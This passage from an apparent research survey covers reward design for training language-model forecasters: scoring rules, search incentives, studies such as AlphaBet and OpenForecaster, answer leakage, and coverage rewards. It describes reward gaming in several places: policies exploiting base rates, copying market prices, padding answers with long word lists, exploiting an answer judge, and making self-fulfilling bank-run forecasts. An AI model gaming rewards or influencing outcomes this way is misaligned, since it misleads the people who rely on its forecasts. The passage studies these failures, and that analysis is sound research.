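The same search is worth more under a simple bet, where the reward is 1 if the forecaster names the side that turns out right and 0 otherwise. The forecaster expects a reward of 0.5 without the search and 0.8 with it, so the search is worth 0.3. But a forecaster who is 60% confident in a side names the same side as one who is 90% confident in it, so reports of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same reward. The bet is proper but not strictly proper, and it no longer rewards calibration.

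A designer can mix the two rewards. For each mixture, the table shows how much the search adds to the expected reward, and how much expected reward a forecaster who believes 60% loses by saying 90%.

| Reward | Value of the search | Loss from overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Brier only | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Half Brier, half bet | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| One-tenth Brier, nine-tenths bet | 0.279 | 0.009 |
| Bet only | 0.300 | 0 |

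### The best rule for a single decision to look

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, worked out which proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to make an effort. In their model, the forecaster either makes an effort and receives evidence, or does nothing and reports the prior. They limit scores to between 0 and 1 because otherwise a designer could make any effort worthwhile by scaling up the scores.

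Their answer is easiest to see on a graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against the probability it believes. For any proper rule this curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards or runs straight. A search moves the forecaster from the prior to a point on one side or the other, and its value is the average height of those points minus the height at the prior. The more sharply the curve bends at the prior, the more the search is worth. The Brier curve is a shallow bowl, whereas the best curve is a V with its tip exactly at the prior. With a 50% prior this V-shaped rule is the simple bet, so the example search can be worth at most 0.3 under any rule on this scale.

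To build the V-shaped rule, a designer needs to know only the prior, not what the search might reveal. But a mistake about the prior can remove the incentive to search. Suppose an event has a 10% prior, and a search would raise the probability to 40% one time in five and otherwise lower it to 2.5%. If the designer assumes a 50% prior, the rule rewards the forecaster for naming the likelier outcome. The forecaster says "no" whatever the search finds, so searching doesn't raise the expected score. Under the correct V-shaped rule, the forecaster says whether the chance is above or below 10%. Saying "above" scores 1 if the event happens, saying "below" scores 1/9 if it doesn't, and a wrong call scores 0. Searching now raises the expected score by 0.067, compared with 0.0225 under the Brier score.

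The Brier score works without knowledge of the prior, and Li and colleagues calculate how much this can weaken the incentive for effort. If the best rule for a situation would make effort worth *c*, the Brier score makes it worth at least *c*². The example with the 50% prior is a worst case, since 0.09 is exactly 0.3². They also prove that no single rule used for every prior can guarantee more than 32*c*², so the Brier score's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best possible for such a rule.

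Averaging scores across several questions, the usual method, can also weaken the incentive to investigate. Li and colleagues encountered this problem in peer grading, where students assess each other's work on several criteria. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on each of ten yes-or-no questions, and a single investigation gives each question an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming certain. If the reward is the average of ten simple bets, investigating raises the expected reward by 0.05. If the forecaster may choose which one question counts, it raises the expected reward by about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that at least one question becomes certain. The drawback is that the other nine reports earn nothing, however careful they are.

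### Knowing when to stop

Researchers usually have to decide many times whether to look further. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with a biased coin. An expert can flip the coin as often as they like today, at a fixed cost per flip, and then has to state the chance that it will land heads tomorrow. The expert flips until another flip is no longer worth its cost. For each proper rule, Neyman and colleagues calculate an *incentivization index*, which measures the expected error of the final report. A lower index means a more precise report.

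Under the Brier score, each extra flip adds less to the expert's expected reward. After *n* flips, with heads estimated at *p*, the next flip adds about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². If a flip costs 0.0001, an expert with a roughly fair coin stops after about 50 flips, with a typical error of 7 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many flips, by which point the next flip adds only a sixteenth as much. To get that precision, the designer would have to multiply the reward by 16 or cut the cost of a flip to a sixteenth.

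With a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the same expert stops after about 22 flips. Under the log score, one more flip after *n* flips raises the expected score by about 1/(2*n*²) whatever the coin's bias, so the expert flips a coin that rarely lands heads as many times as a fair one. Neyman and colleagues also found the one rule with the lowest index and extended the index to other ways of measuring error. Their simulations suggest that the index remains useful outside the conditions their proofs require.

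### When the designer doesn't know the sources

A designer training a model on thousands of questions doesn't know the model's prior on each one or how good the available sources are. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, Chen and Yu consider a designer who knows only a range of possible situations and wants the scoring rule that maximizes the worst-case value of evidence across them.

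The V-shaped rule is still the best if the designer knows the prior but not the quality of the source. If the prior is unknown, the rule may have its tip in the wrong place, and it did worst of the rules Chen and Yu simulated. Rules made of several straight segments, which their algorithm computes, gave the most even incentive across priors when the sources were closely tied to the truth, but the log score did best when the sources were weak.

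A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a source reports the truth one time in ten and otherwise draws an answer at random from the prior. Consulting it improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025 when the prior is 50%, but by only about 0.0005 when the prior is 5%. The corresponding improvements in the log score are 0.0050 and 0.0035. For the less likely event, the incentive to investigate is therefore about four-fifths smaller under the Brier score, while the log score keeps most of it.

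In an earlier version, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) proved that, for forecasters who can keep collecting samples, the log score is best in the limit for coin-flip problems like the one above, and the Brier score is best for a more general class of estimates from large samples. Both results compare only smooth rules. They bound the expected score of an honest forecaster rather than every possible score, because the log score has no lower bound.

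This theory favours the ordinary strictly proper rules over the V-shaped one for a model facing questions with unknown priors. It also gives some reason to prefer the log score when many events are rare. The five-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues can't test this, because the articles came with the questions.

### What effort costs a model

The expert in these models gives up time or money to learn something. A language model gives up nothing comparable unless the training setup requires it to. Designers create this requirement in several ways.

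Some designers set hard limits on searching. In an experiment in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the prompt permitted unlimited searches, but the software allowed only four turns and ran only the first query in each search call. Other designers penalize length or discount the reward for each step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one method that discounts longer search paths and two that instead reward retries or extra searches. A bonus for searching is easy to game, because a pointless query may earn as much as a useful one.

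A penalty for searching can also discourage good searches. If each search reduces the reward by 0.01, the 80-or-20 search is still worthwhile under the Brier score, but the 55-or-45 search now loses 0.0075 on average. A designer who adds a length penalty to save money may therefore teach the model to skip small checks.

If searches are limited but not penalized, any search with a positive value raises the expected reward. In theory, the best policy then searches until it reaches the limit or nothing more could change its forecast, under both the Brier score and the bet. A paid expert works out the value of a search before making it. *Value of Information* (2026) shows how a model that can ask its user questions could do the same. The algorithm samples plausible replies, estimates how much each would improve the final decision, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden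 of asking. But ordinary reinforcement learning has no such step and just reinforces the attempts that happened to score well.

*ToolGate* (2026) points out that a single attempt can't show what a tool call was worth, because it shows the result with the call or without it, but not both. GRPO partly solves this by comparing attempts at the same question, provided that some of them search and others don't, but the comparison is noisy. In the 80-or-20 example, an attempt that searches scores 0.21 higher than one that doesn't if the evidence points the right way, and 0.39 lower if it points the wrong way. The average advantage is 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.24. It takes about 7 independent questions for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the advantage. For the 55-or-45 search, it takes about 400. A model may therefore never learn to make small checks, even when the score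 doesn't penalize them.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, describe agents that stop too early even though the reward favours looking. In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup settles the answer. The reward for a correct answer shrinks slightly with each step, but a rational expert would still lift the cup unless the discount were very steep. The untrained models often guessed. Even when they had written that several answers were still possible, they guessed on between 3% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task. Training on the outcome reward didn't fix this, and on average it made the models less accurate. Lucky guesses still earned a reward, which reinforced guessing.

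Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each step by comparing it with what the evidence so far justified. Their simulator has the rules of the puzzle built in, so it can compute the exact probability of every possible answer and the expected benefit of another look. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that ended in an answer with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%. Given the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than the untrained ones, so the improvement came from looking for longer. The method depends on a simulator that can list every possible answer, and nobody has one for news or open scientific questions.

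### Splitting the loss into two gaps

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a forecaster to do its own searching and measured how much of the improvement came from better evidence. Their analysis compares three probabilities for the same event on the same date:

- the best forecast that the whole archive available on that date would support
- the best forecast that the evidence the agent actually gathered would support
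- the forecast that the agent stated.

The *information gap* is the expected score the agent loses by leaving part of the archive unread. The *reporting gap* is the expected score it loses when its stated forecast differs from the one its gathered evidence supports.

Suppose an agent has read enough of an archive to justify a forecast of 60%. Reading the rest would move the justified forecast to 80% in half of such cases and to 40% in the other half. The agent reports 70%. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is the average squared distance between the agent's report and the forecast the whole archive supports. This equality holds only on average; when the whole archive supports 80%, the agent's exaggeration happens to bring it closer to the best forecast.

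Ye and colleagues prove that maximising a strictly proper score is the same as minimising the sum of the two gaps, as long as no information about the outcome leaks in from outside the dated archive. The designer needs to know only what eventually happened, not either of the ideal forecasts. The proof doesn't guarantee that both gaps shrink, because a model could improve its score by reporting better while searching no better, or even worse.

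### Training AlphaBet

AlphaBet is GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, trained further on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. It forecast each event on several dates before the event was settled, which gave 3,965 tasks. On each date it could search a news archive that ended that day, read full articles and run short programs before giving a probability for every listed outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool names. The training used GRPO but did not divide by the spread of rewards within each group.

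The model faced no penalty for searching as long as each call used a valid tool name. For each forecast, it could make up to 200 tool calls over 80 rounds, and the token limit applied to each turn separately.

Ye and colleagues tested the model on 230 later events (797 forecasts in all) and on FutureX, another set of forecasting questions. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the listed outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the earlier scores for yes-or-no questions.

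| Forecaster | Accuracy, 230 events | Brier score | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| AlphaBet with a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
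| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought the model close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, but not to the level of the prediction market. By the log score, AlphaBet on average gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market gave it, compared with about half for the untrained model.

Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date per event, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The two training runs had the same number of updates, but the model trained on several dates saw almost four times as many different tasks.

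The notebook let the model carry its findings from one date to the next, but it didn't improve the results. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because they rewarded each date separately. A useful note made in March could improve the forecast in April, but the reward for April didn't reinforce writing the note.

### Better evidence or better use of it

The Brier score fell by 0.105, but this figure alone doesn't show whether AlphaBet had learned to find better evidence, to use evidence better, or both. To separate the two skills, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that each model had gathered, without its reasoning or forecasts. They then asked four models without tools to forecast from each collection. If the same model forecasts better with AlphaBet's collection, the evidence is better. If AlphaBet forecasts better than the untrained model with the same collection, it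 uses the evidence better.

| Reader | No evidence | Untrained model's evidence | AlphaBet's evidence | Gain from AlphaBet's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.012 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.016 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.014 |

All four readers did better with AlphaBet's evidence than with the untrained model's, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of them, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had no connection with the training, so AlphaBet hadn't just learned to find articles that suited its own way of reading. But the gain was only roughly a tenth to a sixth of the improvement from having the untrained model's evidence instead of none, which was about 0.10 to 0.12. The test also doesn't show whether AlphaBet searched better or just collected more evidence.

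Better reporting made a larger difference. With the same evidence, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by 0.058 to 0.060. More than half of this advantage, 0.035, remained when neither model had any evidence. Without evidence, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome an equal probability, and AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. Much of AlphaBet's improvement may therefore have come from learning not to guess confidently when it knew nothing.

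Changing both the evidence and the reader improves the score by 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628 (lower is better). About a fifth of this gain comes from the evidence. The remaining 0.031 of the overall improvement doesn't appear in the reader test. Some of it may come from formatting, because the main evaluation gave unusable forecasts the worst possible score, while the reader test treated them as giving every outcome equal probability.

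### A forecaster that searched less

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with their reproduction of OpenForecaster, an earlier method that supplies evidence with each question. They used 52,183 questions generated from news articles, each with up to five passages attached. During training, the model couldn't search. It read the passages, answered and stated its confidence. During testing, it had the same tools as the other models.

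The model that had practised only on fixed evidence made an average of 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on the 230 events worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, although its score on FutureX improved from 0.612 to 0.583. Ye and colleagues think it gained less than AlphaBet because practising only on fixed evidence improved its reporting but left it drawing on less evidence.

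This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The reader test didn't include this model's evidence, so nobody measured how much the missing searches hurt. The answer format may also have lowered its score on the 230 events. The model could name only one outcome and a confidence, so it couldn't show when it had two serious candidates. The scoring spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes, about seven on average.

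The drop in searching is still a warning about calibration training in general. The reward for this model did not penalize searching, and 12.4 calls is far below the limit of 200, so neither a penalty nor the limit can explain the drop. The model more likely learned to answer straight after reading the passages it was given, as it did in every training example, and kept doing so in a setting where it could have searched further.

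## Using future events as the answer key

AlphaBet trained on events that were already over, so Ye and colleagues could look up the outcomes. Those outcomes couldn't have been in the base model's training data, because every forecast date fell after that model's release.

A policy trained this way gets no reward for sounding convincing, because its score depends on what happened. The answer is also missing from the model's training data, so the model has to reason from the evidence available at the time of the prediction. Developers could use events that haven't happened yet, but the web post *OpenForecaster* points out that they would wait weeks for each reward. Most therefore use events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the training data.

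### From news to questions

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a news archive frozen at a cutoff date. An automated pipeline uses only that archive to write yes-or-no questions about events that should be settled later. The model being trained reads a question and articles dated no later than the cutoff, and gives a probability that the event will happen. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads later news and records whether the event happened. Turtel and colleagues drop articles with missing or unclear dates, and questions that Gemini can't settle with high confidence.

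Gemini never sees the forecasts, so the policy can't persuade it to reach a particular verdict. Random mistakes in its verdicts only add noise, but if it recorded "no" whenever the press hadn't covered an event, the policy would learn to forecast press coverage rather than whether events happen.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) create forecasting questions from articles that report an outcome. One language model writes up to three questions per article, each with a short answer taken from the text, such as a name or a place. A second model checks the questions, picks the best one and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away.

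| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| News articles | 248,321 |
| Questions written | 744,963 |
| Valid: forward-looking, with one clear answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer no longer given away | 150,500 |
| Answer of a suitable type (no numbers) | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. Rewriting fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a simple text search caught the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

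Working backwards can also leak information in a subtler way that no text search can catch. One of their example questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording reveals that a confirmation is coming, which a forecaster a month earlier might not have known. Writing questions only from earlier news avoids this, but some of those questions never get a clear answer.

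Free-form answers also require a judge again, to decide whether "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Hinton", for example. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model, which agreed with a larger one on about 97% of answers. Manual checks found both at least 95% accurate. This judge reads what the policy writes, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit its errors.

### What training achieved

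Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported an early success in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The table gives Brier scores from this paper, which combines seven forecasts per question, and from *Future-as-Label*, which uses one. Scores on different test sets aren't comparable.

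| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After | Larger or stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI o1) |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

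Each trained model beat a stronger or much larger one, but the Polymarket price scored 0.151, far better than the 14B model. The untrained Qwen3-32B was also a weak baseline, given that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The 2025 study also shows that GRPO's division by the group's spread causes overconfidence in forecasts of real events. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote sentence fragments. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish when they trained on the larger set.

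Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster by training Qwen3-8B on their news questions and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 302 later free-form questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size.

For the free-form questions, the reward was RLCR plus a second correctness bonus. With RLCR alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This fits RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions, where improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right adds 0.03 to the expected reward. The second bonus raises that gain to 0.13. With it, the model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time and got more questions right, and its Brier score was no worse.

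In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Research agents gathered the evidence for each question beforehand. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and software turned these into a probability. Forecasts were scored on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% every time earns 0. On a 2025 Metaculus tournament, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Without the research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

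### Against human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

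"Indistinguishable" means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing the two are equal. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system but about 0.15 for the others. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the questions put to the newest models, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it works with superforecasters, but the institute concedes the point and plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

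Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse on these questions than the market price did. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, and Good Judgment suspects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that some do.

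Professional forecasters have done better than bots on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the site's own analyses, compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments, the last in mid-2025. The professionals won all four, by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points, though the 9-point lead could be due to chance. As of May 2026, the professionals still led every individual bot on the site's running leaderboard.

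None of this is strong evidence for or against training on future events. Mantic's system beat most professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup using models that Mantic hadn't trained for forecasting. Cassi's system relies on search, filtering and a combination of several models.

### How little one outcome shows

If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 will score better than one who says 0.7 on 70% of such events, even though the 0.9 forecast has a worse expected Brier loss (0.25 against 0.21). The difference takes many events to show. Over ten events, the overconfident forecaster still comes out ahead about 15% of the time and ties about 23% of the time.

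A forecast that is off by *d* from the true probability *p* adds *d*² to the squared error on average, but the amount added on a single event has a standard deviation of 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The average increase reaches two standard errors after 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² independent events.

| Forecast when the true chance is 0.7 | Average extra loss | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 84 |
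| 0.80 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 1,344 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. The events also have to be independent, so thirty questions about one election count as far fewer than thirty independent ones. A test set of 300 questions can reveal gross overconfidence but not a steady error of five points.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise disturbs training. Levy used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. The model's reward was based on a random "yes" or "no" drawn with that chance instead of on the true answer. In one run the model learned nearly as well as with the true answers, but in another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

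Levy then replaced outcomes with the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. If the target is a price of 70%, a forecast of 70% always scores better than one of 90%. After this training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But because traders' prices now determine the reward, a model trained this way can at best reproduce the market, including its mistakes.

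### Leaks

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks of the answer through the evidence from leaks through what the model already knows. Search engines cause many of the leaks through evidence, because a publisher may update an article after its stated date and later events influence which old articles rank highly. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched fixed monthly snapshots of the news and stopped a month before each question's resolution date. This excluded the most recent evidence, but the articles still improved accuracy by 9 to 18%.

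In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues used a commercial search service and had another model flag test questions whose headlines revealed too much. They also found that the choice of questions could leak answers. If a developer collects settled questions in June, one that asks whether something will happen by December can only have been settled early because it happened, so a policy could learn to answer "yes" to distant deadlines. The researchers therefore kept only test questions whose original deadline had passed.

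A model may already know the outcome of an event that happened before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. *Future-as-Label* trains Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated from July 2024 and assumes that the outcomes came after the cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no published cutoff, and its developers released it only in April 2025. The model's score of 0.247 before this training suggests that it didn't know many of the answers. Ye and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using only events after a model's release. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

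Training can also create leaks. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it began to memorise outcomes. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned from events that came after the test questions. Testing only on questions dated after all the training data would rule this out.

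### Rewarding "probably not"

Most events that news articles suggest might happen by a given date don't happen. A model can earn a good score by learning little more than this. In the tournament before Mantic's test, 18.8% of outcomes were "yes", and giving that probability for every question on the test scores 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's 45.8.

*Future-as-Label* does not report a score for a constant forecast. Its authors, Turtel and colleagues, later used the same method to build questions for a comparison of scoring rules, and a constant forecast scores about 0.204 on those. If the earlier questions were similar, the trained model's 0.198 is only slightly better. In the later comparison, training also moved forecasts towards low probabilities, while the AUROC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751 at best. This suggests that the models learned more about how often events happen than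 about which ones will.

Subtracting the constant forecast's score from the reward won't help, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question and the subtraction is the same for all of them. Dropping "no" questions until half the answers are "yes" teaches the policy a false base rate, which it will still apply after training. It is better to pick questions on which the base rate is a poor guide, and to report every result next to the constant forecast's score. Free-form questions, such as who the next prime minister will be, also help because a policy can't answer them with "probably not".

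### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI states probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

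*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point. Here there are three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Calculating the expected Brier loss from their formula shows which forecast scores best.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
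|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, but it helps cause the run, and that makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, even when there is only one honest forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

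They offer two kinds of remedy. The first applies to yes-or-no questions. If the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. The second is to change how the forecaster learns, so that it fits observed outcomes without being rewarded for influencing them. Repeatedly retraining on observed outcomes does this, and prediction markets have a similar effect. Both lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point, but not necessarily the good one, since 10% and 90% are equally honest forecasts in the bank example.

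When a developer trains on live forecasts that people have read and acted on, the forecasts can affect the outcomes used to score them. Training on past events avoids this problem, since a forecast made now can't change what happened last year. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's open problems.

### Slow questions and questions without an outcome

Developers can use past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, but only for questions that resolve fairly soon. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days or weeks. Using a question that takes ten years to resolve would require a model whose training data ended ten years ago.

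*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models to predict events whose outcomes are not yet known. It stores each attempt, fills in the reward when the outcome arrives, and then replays the attempt to update the model. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. But the longer an outcome takes to arrive, the older the version of the model that produced the stored attempt. The method also can't score questions that never resolve, such as why a war began or whether an argument in ethics is sound.

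No experiment can directly score a forecaster on questions without known answers, so the evidence that forecasting skill carries over to them is indirect. After forecasting training, OpenForecaster was better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. This shows that the improvement in calibration extends beyond news questions, but the questions in these three tests all have known answers.

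Forecasts can also be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, for example, should add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on predictions up to 2028 and report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, though the table in the web post gives only 15% and 4% overall. By the first measure, errors on questions joined by "and" fell by 75%, but errors on questions and their opposites rose by 46%. That could happen if the model had learned to answer "probably not" to both a question and its opposite. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who always says 50% passes the test of opposites.

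Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over, even to another question format. When Chandak and colleagues trained only on free-form questions, the model didn't improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament about long-term risks to humanity. The two groups did about equally well, so the superforecasters' record on other questions gave them no clear advantage. The short-term scores also can't show which group to trust about the long term.

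## Paying for the considerations an answer leaves out

Some questions, such as whether the voting age should be 16, will never have an outcome to score answers against, but people have usually written about them. Even a text that reaches the wrong conclusion may contain points that a good answer has to address.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a coverage reward, which uses only those points. The researchers list the considerations in a human-written text, and the reward is the share of the list that the model mentions. If the text contains ten considerations and the model mentions six, the reward is 0.6.

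The more common way to learn from human texts is to train a model to reproduce them. That penalises the model for every idea the human didn't have, which works badly when the texts vary in quality. A coverage reward doesn't penalise extra ideas or a different conclusion. For example, a churchman's treatise against Copernicus might argue that if the earth moved, the stars would seem to shift over the year, and that nobody had seen them do so. A chatbot would earn credit for raising this point even if it then said Copernicus might still be right.

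The reward also gives no credit for points the human missed. If two answers mention the same six points and one adds a decisive objection of this kind, both score 0.6, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the better answer more than the other.

The training questions came from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion), a collection of digitised books, and highly cited scientific papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The post reports very large improvements on subjects and measures of truth-seeking that the model hadn't trained on. It attributes them to much longer reasoning, which prompting alone couldn't produce in the untrained model. The trained model also began writing its answers as forecasting reports with stated probabilities, although neither the questions nor the reward involved forecasting.

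The researchers' impression is that the model became better at brainstorming considerations but not obviously better at judging them. Training next on the Brier score seemed natural, since that score rewards turning considerations into a well-judged probability. The combination worked poorly, and the researchers advise using one or the other, depending on what the model is for. They don't explain the failure. Perhaps the Brier score doesn't reward breadth itself, so the second round of training undid what the first had taught.

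### Listing everything

The easiest way to get a high coverage reward is to mention everything that might be on the reference list. An extra point can match one on the list and can't lower the score, so a policy that is very good at maximizing this reward would write very long answers. Longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence that coverage training has worked, and gains on other measures matter more.

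Something similar happened in *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), which trained a model to name emotions in its own words. The score ignored synonyms and rewarded matches with a reference list, and the model learned to produce long strings of emotion words. The remedy was a length penalty. When the model gives more words than the reference list contains, the strictest version divides the score by *n* − *m* + 1, where *n* is the number of words the model gives and *m* is the number in the list. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the same exploit and describes looser penalties.

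Another remedy is to count precision, the share of the model's points that match the reference list. The F1 score combines precision with coverage. It equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the model's list and the reference list. The table applies both remedies to three invented answers, using a reference list of ten points.

| Answer | Points made | Matches | Coverage | F1 | Coverage with strict length penalty |
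|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Complete, plus one new idea | 11 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Everything the model can think of | 60 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Coverage alone gives the second and third answers the same score. The strict penalty separates them, but it scores the complete answer below the selective one because of a single new idea. That is tolerable for emotion labels, where the reference list should be complete. When the reference is a human essay, the penalty brings back the problem coverage was meant to fix, because the model again loses reward for including an idea the essay lacks. F1 penalizes new ideas less but has the same problem.

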